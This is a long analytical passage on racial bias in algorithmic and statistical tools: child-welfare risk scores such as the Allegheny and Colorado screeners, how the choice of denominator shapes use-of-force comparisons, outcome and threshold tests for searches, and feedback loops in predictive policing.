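The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, raises this feedback problem and also examines choices that the developers had treated as technical, such as using the highest score of any child in the household. If three siblings score 5, 10 and 18, the screener sees a high-risk family even if the call was about the child who scored 5. Under this rule, the model would have labelled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. The children's individual scores were distributed much more evenly by race, except at scores of 1 and 20. Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children.

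The audit also objects to inputs that record whether anyone in the household has ever had contact with a public system, however long ago.

| Referred households, 2010–2014 | With a Black member | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Someone has been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Someone has qualified for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

When the auditors retrained the model without these inputs, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen child who was removed above one who wasn't. So the county could drop the inputs and lose almost no accuracy, but the racial gap in high-risk labels would narrow only slightly. Among referrals listing five or more people, that gap fell from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6, probably because the remaining records carry much of the same information.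 The AUC also measures only how well the model predicts removals. If agencies remove children partly because their parents are poor, a record of poverty improves that prediction without helping to identify which children are in danger.

The version the auditors studied also used records of mental health and addiction treatment. If the alleged perpetrator had such a record, it could raise the score by up to three points, even when all other records were identical. The writer Virginia Eubanks, quoted by WITF (2021), points out that the county has no data on parents who pay for private therapy or drug treatment. Two parents with the same illness can therefore get different scores because one has better insurance.

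Families filed civil rights complaints in the autumn of 2022, and the Justice Department began looking into possible disability discrimination, according to Fortune (2023). One complaint concerned the Hackney family. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* describes their case. The department does not appear to have announced an outcome.

The developers say that their work is transparent and their models are public, the Associated Press reported in 2023. The county points to an ethical review it obtained before launch. The review found the tool appropriate largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives, and argued that not using the most accurate measure would also raise ethical problems. This argument depends on how well accuracy was measured. The county's other main reply is that screeners make the decisions and can overrule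 the tool.

### What screeners do with the scores

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, compared screeners' actual decisions with what would have happened if the county had obeyed the scores automatically. They had published the comparison earlier that year and repeated it after the county sent corrected data. These are the corrected figures:

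| Children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, simulated | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Screeners using the tool produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone. The gaps originally reported were 9 and 20 points. The simulated rule would also have investigated more children of both races, so some of its larger gap may come from a looser cutoff. The original analysis found the tool alone more accurate than the screeners (51.0% to 46.5%), but the corrected analysis found it slightly less accurate (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is better.

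Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is a fair defence of the county's practice, but the comparison still shows how unequal the scores are. Screeners also seem able to spot some bad scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores, and found that screeners were less likely to follow the wrong ones.

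Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 neglect reports from before and after the launch. Before the launch, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. After the launch, that gap shrank by 3.3 points. The gap in removals within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or about half, although that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool and disclose a financial interest in a data analytics company.

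The result from Rittenhouse's team looks more favourable than the 0.7-point change in Stapleton's figures, mainly because they start from a larger gap. Both studies put the gap after the launch at between 7 and 8 points. But Stapleton's team counted children and had data only from 2015, while Rittenhouse's team counted reports and had data from 2010.

The gap in investigations narrowed most among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where it fell by 6 points and stayed lower. Across all reports, it fell sharply at first and then partly rebounded. This suggests that the default to investigate had more effect than the score itself. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) similarly found, in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, that workers disregarded middling scores, noticed extreme ones, and rarely changed a decision to match the score.

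The tool may have improved decisions as well as making them more equal. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a missed case whenever screeners turned away a report and the agency removed a child within the next six months. Missed cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports about white children, and from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports about Black children. The proportional drop was larger for white children, so the county may have narrowed the gap partly by investigating more high-risk white families. But when the agency investigates more high-scoring families by default, fewer of them can count as missed, whether or not the investigations help. Removals also depend on the agency's own judgement. The researchers accept that some removals are mistaken, but doubt that the tool changed how often this happens.

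The tool still appears to be in use. The county describes it in the present tense, and the July 2026 article calls its third version the latest. Oregon stopped using its own algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, both partly because of concerns about race.

### A trial judged by hospital records

Grimon and Mills tested the Colorado tool in a randomised trial of 4,681 children in one large county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and agreed on whether to investigate. For randomly chosen households, they could also look up the children's scores. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

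Like the Allegheny tool, this one predicted removal within two years. Its inputs came mainly from the family's history with the agency and included nothing about the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Workers didn't have to consult the tool, but they wrote down a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

The researchers judged the tool by hospital records from across the state, which neither the developers nor the screening teams had used. Later hospital visits for injury fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children without the tool to about 13 with it. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). An index combining injuries with five other kinds of visit, such as those for substance exposure, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered all six measures in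 advance, but not this way of combining them. Visits in which doctors recorded maltreatment were too rare to show a clear effect.

Grimon and Mills found no detectable change in the agency's own records of new reports and removals, but their trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. A fall in removals would also have been much harder to interpret than a fall in injuries, because fewer removals could mean that children were safer or that the agency was missing more danger.

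With the tool, teams seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and high-scoring children no more often than before, so the benefit did not come from following the scores. The children they decided not to investigate had less harm recorded at hospitals afterwards, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Teams also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often in their notes when they had a score. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation.

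A tool that predicts an agency decision can therefore help protect children, even if that decision is an imperfect measure of danger. The scores carried some information about danger, since children in the control group with higher scores had more harm recorded by hospitals, including within the main racial and ethnic groups. But scores can rise with harm in every group and still overstate the danger for one of them.

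Hospital records are not a perfect measure of maltreatment either. They include ordinary accidents, miss neglect that never sends a child to hospital, and don't measure the burden an investigation places on a family. Groups may also differ in how readily they go to hospital. Random assignment deals with that problem in comparisons of children with and without the tool, but not in comparisons of Black and white children. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) describes an earlier study that compared Allegheny scores with hospital injuries among 47,305 children. Random assignment also avoids a weakness in that study. Moon and colleagues warn that such a comparison can mislead, because agencies are likely to step in when a family looks risky and may prevent the injuries that the score predicted.

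### Black children with low scores

Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With the tool, the rates were about the same. The researchers found no sign that low-scoring Black children came to more harm as a result, but they had too few cases to rule it out.

Only 170 children in the trial, or 3.6%, were recorded as Black. Splitting them by score and by access to the tool leaves groups as small as 23, in which one family with three children can change the rate by 13 percentage points. The direction of the change is therefore more believable than its size. The estimated 13-point fall in investigations of Black children across all scores is also imprecise.

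The score that defines "low risk" in this comparison is based on past removals. If agencies used to remove Black children too readily, the model probably overstated their risk, and there was especially little reason to investigate a Black child who still scored low. If agencies overlooked danger to Black children, some of the low scores understated the risk, and fewer investigations could have left children unprotected.

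The trial provides less evidence on whether the tool narrowed differences in harm. Estimated gaps in the hospital index by race, ethnicity, sex and income fell by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result that came from a software error. The county is 92% white and richer than average, so it is a poor guide to a place like Allegheny, where half of neglect reports involve a Black child.

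Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores. It would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own, with no sign of a larger reduction in harm for them. This agrees with the Allegheny simulation and is another reason not to treat the score as a decision.

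### A national model without an outside check

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe a system that uses its score more directly. Their organisation, Eticas, audited a national child-welfare model in an unnamed Latin American country in 2019–20. The model used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children, whether or not anyone had reported them. Each month it produced lists of children for local offices in pilot areas to prioritise, with alerts for the top 5%.

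The score estimated how close a child was to entering a protection programme that separates children from their families, although officials described it as her risk of having her rights violated. The developers had tried five possible targets and kept this one because the model could predict it best. But a target can be easy to predict because agencies keep acting on the same visible facts. Children suffering serious abuse might never enter the programme because it was full, a judge decided against it, or the agency had never heard of them, and the model learned to score such children as safe.

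The advertised AUC was 0.94, but at the alert threshold the model caught only 73% of the children who were later separated. About 3 children in 1,000 were separated, so if these rates hold nationally, every 100,000 children would include 300 separations and produce 5,000 alerts. The alerts would cover 219 of the separated children and miss 81. About 4,780 alerts would be for children the agency never separated. Some of those children may still have been in danger, but they can't be identified from the model's target, which is separation.

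Children with a relative who had been through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. Predicted risk also rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, and the auditors concluded that the model in practice detected poverty. Children who were citizens were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to be rated high-risk, even though migrant children may well face more danger. Many migrant children lack a national identity number, so they probably appear less often in the records.

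The Colorado tool also predicted separation from the family, but in Colorado a team was already reviewing a specific allegation, and researchers could test whether children were hurt less often. The audit of the Latin American system had no comparable measure of harm, so it can't show how many children the system helped or overlooked. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The auditors assume the model is still used to score children.

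## Police stops and use of force: the choice of comparison

Police in the United States shot and killed 497 white people and 259 Black people in 2015, according to the Washington Post's database. To compare the risk to each group, a researcher has to divide those deaths by something. Tregle, Nix and Alpert (2018), in *Disparity Does Not Mean Bias*, tried seven denominators, which give these results for 2015:

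| Deaths divided by | Black deaths per million | White deaths per million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Police-initiated contacts | 102 | 30 | 3.4 |
| Traffic stops | 129 | 36 | 3.6 |
| Street stops | 478 | 188 | 2.5 |
| All arrests | 118 | 86 | 1.4 |
| Arrests for violent crime | 1,843 | 2,141 | 0.9 |
| Arrests for weapons offences | 5,849 | 7,770 | 0.8 |

So the same deaths can support the claim that police were three times as likely to kill a Black person as a white person, or that they were slightly less likely to.

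### What each denominator assumes

Dividing use-of-force counts by population shows how heavily the burden falls on each group. It shows bias only if Black and white people encounter the police equally often and in equally dangerous situations. Tregle and colleagues consider this denominator fundamentally flawed because police stop Black people more often. But if some of those stops are unjustified, the extra risk they bring is part of what critics of the police object to, and the other denominators leave it out.

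Dividing by contacts assumes that a typical contact is equally dangerous for each group. If officers stop Black drivers on weaker grounds, the extra stops will mostly be harmless, which lowers the Black death rate per stop. The contact figures are also rough, because they come from a household survey that leaves out homeless people and are averages for years between 2002 and 2011.

Tregle and colleagues spell out three assumptions behind dividing by arrests: police shoot in response to apparent danger, criminal behaviour is a fair stand-in for that danger, and arrests are a fair stand-in for criminal behaviour. The second is doubtful because many fatal shootings begin with a traffic stop, a domestic disturbance or a call about someone who is mentally ill. The third is also doubtful, since Fogliato's team found that an offender's chance of arrest varies by race. A modest error would change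 the result. If about 19,500 of the 140,543 arrests of Black people for violent crime (14%) would not have happened to white people who did the same things, the ratio of 0.9 would rise to 1.0. If police instead miss more violent crime by Black offenders, the true ratio is below 0.9.

A narrower denominator gets closer to the moment of the shooting, but who is counted in it depends more on earlier police decisions. In one southwestern department, among people at whom officers had pointed a gun, the odds that officers fired were about a third as high for Black people as for others. But officers there had pointed guns at four times as many Black people as white people.

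### Fryer's results for lower-level force and shootings

The economist Roland Fryer (2019), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force*, found racial differences in lower-level force but none in shootings. To study lower-level force, he used records of about five million New York City street stops from 2003 to 2013. Officers had recorded actions such as grabbing someone, pushing him against a wall or drawing a weapon.

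Officers used some force in 15.3% of stops of white people, and were 53% more likely to use it on Black people. In the working-paper version, Fryer found that controlling for age, sex, the circumstances of the stop and the person's behaviour barely changed the gap. Then also comparing stops within the same precinct and year reduced it to 18% higher odds. But if police are rougher with everyone in mostly Black precincts, a comparison within precincts leaves out that part of the gap. The gap also remained large among people whom officers recorded as fully compliant, did not arrest, and found carrying nothing illegal.

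For shootings, Fryer compared cases in which Houston officers fired their guns with a sample of arrests in which lethal force was more likely to be justified, such as those for assaulting an officer or resisting arrest. With all his controls, the odds that officers shot at Black suspects were 27% lower than for suspects who were neither Black nor Hispanic, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out equal odds.

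The result for lower-level force uses all recorded stops as its denominator, while the result for shootings uses a set of dangerous arrests. Fryer shows that the choice of denominator greatly changes the result. Relative to the population of young men, Black people in Houston were 4.35 times as likely as others to be involved in a police shooting. The figure was 1.01 relative to arrests for a range of crimes and 0.87 relative to felony arrests. Officers also have discretion over charges such as resisting or evading arrest, so if they bring those charges more readily against Black people, the shooting rate per arrest for Black people will look too low. Fryer acknowledges that his result doesn't rule out racial differences in whether such encounters happen. He adds that the departments chose to share their data and that the records contain the officers' own accounts.

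### What records of stops leave out

In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo argue that Fryer's approach understates bias even with perfect control variables. Police records cover only the people officers stopped. If officers stop Black people on weaker grounds, the Black and white people in those records were behaving differently when they were stopped.

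Suppose officers see 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people, and in each group 100 are fighting and 200 are jaywalking. The officers stop everyone who is fighting, but only the jaywalkers who are Black. They use force in 40% of stops for fighting and 10% of stops for jaywalking.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for fighting | 100 | 100 |
| Stops for jaywalking | 200 | 0 |
| Uses of force | 60 | 40 |
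| Force per recorded stop | 20% | 40% |

Officers used force on 20 Black jaywalkers whom they would have ignored had they been white. But a researcher who has only stop records that omit the reason for each stop would conclude that officers are twice as likely to use force on white people they stop.

To correct for this, the researcher needs ρ, the share of Black stops that would not have happened to a white person in the same situation. Here ρ is 200/300, or two-thirds. If b and w are the rates of force per stop for Black and white people, then the excess force per Black stop is

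(b − w) + ρw = (0.20 − 0.40) + ⅔ × 0.40 = 0.067,

which is the 20 extra uses of force divided by 300 stops.

Knox and colleagues also estimate the effect of race across all recorded stops, including those of white people. For that they would need to know how often officers use force on Black people who are fighting, a rate that can be called v. Without the reasons for the stops, they can only put limits on it. They assume that force is at least as likely in stops that would happen whatever the person's race, so v is at least b. It is at most b/(1 − ρ), which is the rate if all the force fell on people who were fighting (and it can't exceed 1). If s is the Black share of stops, their bounds come from putting the lowest and highest values of v into

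s[(b − w) + ρw] + (1 − s)(v − w).

In the example, s is 0.75 and v is between 0.20 and 0.60, so the effect is between 0 and 10 extra uses of force per 100 stops, a range that includes the true value of 5.

The method also assumes that police record every use of force, that they never stop a white person whom they would have ignored if he were Black, and that encounters with each group are otherwise comparable after controls.

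For New York, Knox and colleagues took a ρ of 0.32 from earlier research on the city's stops. The usual method implies that 10% of the force used on Black and Hispanic people would not have happened had they been white, and the corrected figure is 39%. Of every 100 uses of force, the usual method attributes 10 to race. The correction adds about 32% of the other 90, or 29, because they took place in stops that would not have happened to a white person. Most of the increase therefore comes from officers' decisions about whom to stop, rather than how they treated people once stopped.

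Their bounds were also far from the usual estimate. For handcuffing, the usual method estimated 3.9 more cases per 1,000 stops if the people stopped were Black instead of white, while the corrected figure was at least 15.5. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) reported in *Corrigendum* that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 in their table of bounds for Black people, and that using 0.32 changes the numbers only slightly.

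The estimate of ρ also depends on the choice of denominator. The 0.32 comes from comparing stops with earlier arrests by race. Fryer had made similar comparisons for New York. He found that Black people were stopped 4.23 times as often as white people relative to the population of young men, 1.43 times relative to arrests for ten kinds of crime, and 1.03 times relative to felony arrests. As a rough guide, those ratios imply a ρ of 0.76, 0.30 and 0.03. A reader who thinks felony arrests are the right comparison will therefore find little to correct.

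### When data on stopped people are enough

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that records of people whom police have already selected can be enough to measure discrimination in a later decision. Their main example is a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people after reading only the arrest files. Even if the arrests were discriminatory, a researcher who has the same files can compare cases that are identical except for race to see whether the prosecutor treats them differently.

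The condition for this is called subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded facts, the race in the file must be unrelated to the decision the prosecutor would make if the file said "Black", and to the decision she would make if it said "white". The condition fails if, for instance, she also reads witness statements that the researcher doesn't have and that are more common in white people's cases. There must also be comparable cases of each race.

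In the street example, a researcher who knew the reason for each stop could compare the people who were fighting and would correctly find no bias in the use of force, because police used it against 40% of each group. But the researcher would have no white jaywalkers to compare with the Black ones, and would miss the bias in the stops. Gaebler and colleagues want to isolate the later decision, whereas Knox and colleagues want to count everything that follows from the officer's first sight of the person.

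Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, answer that subset ignorability is implausible for police use of force. The same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and the officer's mood or suspicion can affect both decisions without appearing in the record. When that happens, they argue, the condition holds only if separate biases cancel exactly. Gaebler and colleagues also call it "challenging" to measure discrimination when one officer makes both decisions, so their argument is much stronger for prosecutors than for Fryer's data.

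In *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) prefer a simpler measure, the causal risk ratio. It measures how many times as likely a person is to face force because of race, including race's effect on whether the person is stopped. In the street example it is 60/40, or 1.5, although the ratio per recorded stop is 0.5. Their reanalysis also suggests that the usual method may severely understate the disparity.

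Force per stop can instead overstate racial bias in the decision to use force. Suppose the officers who stop Black jaywalkers are unusually violent, and would be just as violent towards any white jaywalkers they stopped. Force per stop would then be higher for Black people even though race played no part once the stop began. Knox and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that discretionary stops are no more likely to involve force than other stops.

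*Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* (Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst, 2025) uses differences in how readily officers make arrests to learn about the people missing from the records, much as Baron's team used differences between child protection investigators. In Chicago and Seattle, Black people made up 56% of those arrested but about 49% of those at risk of arrest. This implies that Black people at risk were about 1.3 times as likely to be arrested as others at risk. Force per arrest would then understate the racial difference in force per person at risk.

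Leavitt (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, returns to the New York stops and allows for both discrimination in stops and differences in whom officers encounter. Assuming plausible levels of discrimination in stops, he finds a substantial racial disparity in force. But modest differences in encounters could explain this disparity without discrimination, and census data suggest that differences of that size are possible. Correcting for biased stops is therefore not enough to show that officers discriminate in using force.

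### The outcome test and why it can mislead

Another approach, the outcome test, avoids the choice of denominator by comparing how often searches of each group succeed (the hit rate). If officers find contraband in 40% of searches of white drivers but 28% of searches of Black drivers, they seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

The result can depend on which outcome counts as a successful stop. In the New York data, Fryer found that stops of Black people were less likely than stops of white people to turn up a weapon or contraband, which suggests bias, but more likely to end in arrest, which suggests the opposite. Contraband is the better measure because an arrest is partly the officer's own decision.

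Even with a good measure, a hit rate is an average over everyone searched, while discrimination concerns the bar, the lowest level of suspicion at which an officer will search someone. Comparing hit rates can therefore give the wrong answer about discrimination when groups have different distributions of risk, a problem known as inframarginality. The first two rows below follow an example in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017), and the last two show the opposite error. Each row has 100 drivers at each level of risk, and officers search everyone above the bar.

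| Drivers | Chance of carrying contraband | Bar for a search | Searches | Finds | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, same bar | 5% or 75% | 10% | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Black, same bar | 5% or 50% | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| White, higher bar | 20% or 40% | 30% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Black, lower bar | 20% or 60% | 10% | 200 | 80 | 40% |

In the first pair, officers apply the same search threshold to everyone, but the lower hit rate for Black drivers looks like discrimination. In the second pair, the hit rates are equal even though officers search Black drivers with a 20% chance of carrying contraband and don't search white drivers with the same chance.

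### The threshold test and the nationwide study of stops

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed the threshold test to deal with this. It assumes that an officer estimates each driver's chance of carrying contraband and searches if the estimate is above a threshold, which may differ by race. The test uses a statistical model to estimate the distributions of risk and the thresholds that best explain how often officers searched each group in each place and how often they found contraband. If the estimated threshold is lower for one group, officers are searching that group on less evidence.

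Search and hit rates from a single place don't determine where the bar is. In the table's first row, any bar between 5% and 75% would produce the same 100 searches and 75 finds. The model estimates the bar by assuming that risk follows a particular kind of smooth curve and by combining data from many places, so its conclusions depend partly on the curve's shape.

Emma Pierson and colleagues applied the test on a much larger scale. Their preprint, *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017), covered 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 states, and their 2020 article covered nearly 100 million traffic stops, including stops by city police. They found that the bar for searching Black and Hispanic drivers was lower than for white drivers. In states that legalised recreational marijuana, searches fell for all three groups, but the bar was still lower for Black and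 Hispanic drivers.

The 2020 article also examined who gets stopped, using the "veil of darkness" method that Grogger and Ridgeway introduced in 2006. After sunset, officers have more trouble seeing a driver's race before they pull the car over. Because the time of sunset changes through the year, researchers can compare stops at the same time of the evening in daylight and in darkness. Suppose Black drivers account for 30% of stops at 7 p.m. when it is light and 27% when it is dark. If the same mix of people is on the road and driving the same way, officers' ability to see race would explain the difference, and researchers don't need to know how many Black drivers there are. Pierson and colleagues found that Black drivers made up a smaller share of stops after dark, which suggests bias in the decision to stop.

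The comparison fails if drivers or their behaviour differ between daylight and darkness at the same time of day, as they might between summer and winter. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026) gives the corresponding assumption that the risk of people carrying contraband does not change abruptly around twilight. The method can also miss bias if street lighting lets officers see a driver's race after dark, or if they associate the car or neighbourhood with Black drivers.

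### From searches to conduct

The threshold test and the comparison around sunset are the best evidence here that officers treat some drivers differently because of race. Neither relies on arrests as a measure of crime, and they have different weaknesses, so their agreement about Black drivers carries some weight. But showing that officers search one group on less suspicion doesn't establish how many people in each group carry contraband.

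Suppose police stop 1,000 drivers from each group. They search 50 white drivers and find contraband on 20, and they search 100 Black drivers and find it on 28. The recorded rate of carrying contraband is 1.4 times as high for Black drivers. If officers missed 10 white drivers and 2 Black drivers who were carrying contraband, the true rate is 3% in both groups and the record overstates the difference. If they missed 20 white drivers and 32 Black drivers, the true rates are 4% and 6%, and the record slightly understates it. The threshold test estimates the risk among drivers whom officers didn't search, but it bases that estimate on the assumed curve.

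Stop records also omit drivers whom police never stop, and the number of these drivers depends on where departments send patrols. Knox and colleagues hold patrol patterns fixed, but note that a department could produce racially biased policing through its choice of where to send patrols, even if every officer treated the people he encountered alike.

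## Crime forecasts and pretrial scores built on arrests

An offence leads to an arrest only if the police learn of it, identify a suspect and decide to detain them. Many offenders avoid arrest at one of these stages, and police sometimes arrest innocent people. The share of offenders who avoid arrest varies by offence, by place and sometimes by race, and those differences carry over into any software that learns from arrests.

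### From offence to arrest

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites national figures on how often crimes are reported to the police. Fogliato and colleagues studied the next step, arrest, using about 3.5 million violent crimes that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each crime involved one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White.

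| Offence | Share reported to police | Recorded crimes by White offenders that led to arrest | Recorded crimes by Black offenders that led to arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | not surveyed | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 25% | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 63% | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 61% | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 38% | 57% | 43% |

Multiplying the columns suggests that about 38 in 100 aggravated assaults by White offenders lead to an arrest, but only about 7 in 100 rapes do. These estimates are rough because the reporting figures cover offenders of all races and come from a different sample. A score that predicts re-arrest will therefore tend to give a lower risk rating to someone likely to commit rape than to someone equally likely to commit aggravated assault.

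Most of the racial gap in arrests for assault comes from where the crimes happen. In Memphis, where 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In Nashville, where 57% of offenders were Black, 54% led to an arrest. Each city arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but when the two cities are combined, the arrest rate is 15 percentage points lower for Black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that arrest rates may be low in some places because police resources are thin and because residents who distrust the police cooperate less with investigations.

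These figures cover only crimes known to the police, so arrests may not understate Black offenders' share of all robberies and assaults, even though the figures seem to imply that they do. There is evidence that people report crimes against Black victims more often. More reports and fewer arrests per report could roughly cancel out, which would explain why the racial make-up of people arrested for violence is close to that of the offenders victims describe in surveys.

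Drug offences usually have no victim to call the police, so arrest records depend mostly on where officers look. Surveys find that people of all races use drugs at similar rates, according to an article from The Markup reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Yet Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. Arrests for possession therefore probably overstate the difference in offending between groups, though similar rates of use don't prove similar rates of dealing.

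### How patrols can confirm a forecast

In the 2010s several companies sold software that forecast where crime would happen. The best known was PredPol, whose method came from the study of earthquakes: each recorded crime raises the forecast for that place for a while, like a shock that may bring aftershocks. If the records include crimes that officers discover on patrol, the forecasts can affect their own data:

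1. The software ranks areas by their recorded crime.
2. The department sends patrols to the areas at the top.
3. Officers record offences they find there, and find none in the places they don't visit.
4. The new records go into the software, and those areas rank higher the next day.

Suppose drug offences are equally common in areas A and B, but police have recorded 60 in A and 40 in B because they used to patrol A more. The department now sends every patrol to the area with more recorded offences, and one patrol in ten finds an offence. After 1,000 patrols, the record is 160 for A and 40 for B. A's share of recorded offences has risen from 60% to 80%, even though offences are equally common in both areas.

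Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this in *To predict and serve?* (2016) with data from Oakland, California. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, they ran a published version of PredPol's algorithm on 2010 police records to forecast crime in 2011, then compared the forecasts with a map of drug use estimated from surveys and the census. West Oakland and the area near International Boulevard had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as other areas, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. Estimated drug use was spread much more evenly. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

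The map placed drug use where users live, which is not always where they buy or carry drugs. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback loop doesn't depend on the map, because even a representative record would become unrepresentative once the algorithm began directing patrols.

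Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a version of that claim. In their model, the department splits its patrols in proportion to recorded crime, a milder rule than sending everyone to the top area. If two areas have equal crime, the split eventually settles at a random value that depends on the starting records, so the department never learns that they are equal. If patrols find crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, nearly all patrols eventually go to B. On average,

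new records in B / new records in A = 1.1 × (old records in B / old records in A).

B's share of the new records is always slightly higher than its share of the old ones, so its overall share keeps growing. The forecast is right that B has more crime, but almost every officer eventually goes there because of a difference of one percentage point.

The team also ran the model on the Oakland data. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first area, which would justify giving it 61% of the two areas' patrols. When the model used only crimes found by patrols, it eventually sent every patrol to the first area. Giving equal weight to crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it.

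Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents that patrols find. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department drops 90% of the incidents that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. In the simulations, this brought the forecasts close to the true crime rates. But they accept that the method might fail unless officers find crime, and residents report it, at rates that match true crime. It also can't correct for officers who are quicker to record an offence in one neighbourhood than in another.

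PredPol's main defence was that Lum and Isaac's Oakland simulation didn't represent its product. According to Akpinar and colleagues, the company said it didn't use data on arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. So the simulation showed what the algorithm would do with drug records, but not what PredPol's customers got.

### A field trial and a simulation of victim reports

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses data from a trial of real patrols, run by researchers affiliated with PredPol in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. Officers didn't know who or what had picked them. The algorithm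 used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

The shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third. Total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly.

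This is good evidence that, for these property crimes, switching from an analyst to the algorithm did not greatly change who was arrested, but weaker evidence that the arrests were fair. If the analysts were already sending officers to the wrong places and the algorithm did the same, the test would not detect it. Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the arrests were already biased, and they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The design would also tend to miss a slow feedback loop, because the two kinds of day alternated and any effect on the crime records could influence both kinds.

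Using victims' reports weakens the loop, since residents can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. But victims report crime much less often in some places than in others. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a 2014 survey of its 19 urban districts, where the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33%. They trained a model like PredPol's on the simulated reports and had it choose 50 one-square-kilometre hot spots a day.

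Usaquén had the city's highest victimisation rate and its lowest reporting rate, and the model predicted only 20% as many hot spots as the district really had. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, it predicted 126% as many. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where reporting was also low, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy to count as a hot spot. Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of predicted hot spots closer to the truth in most districts, but the adjusted forecasts often picked the wrong squares because reporting also varied by chance within a district.

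In the United States, this error could send too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods rather than too few. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44% of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. If that holds within a city, victim reports could make crime look higher in Black neighbourhoods than in others with the same amount of crime.

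### Where forecasting stands now

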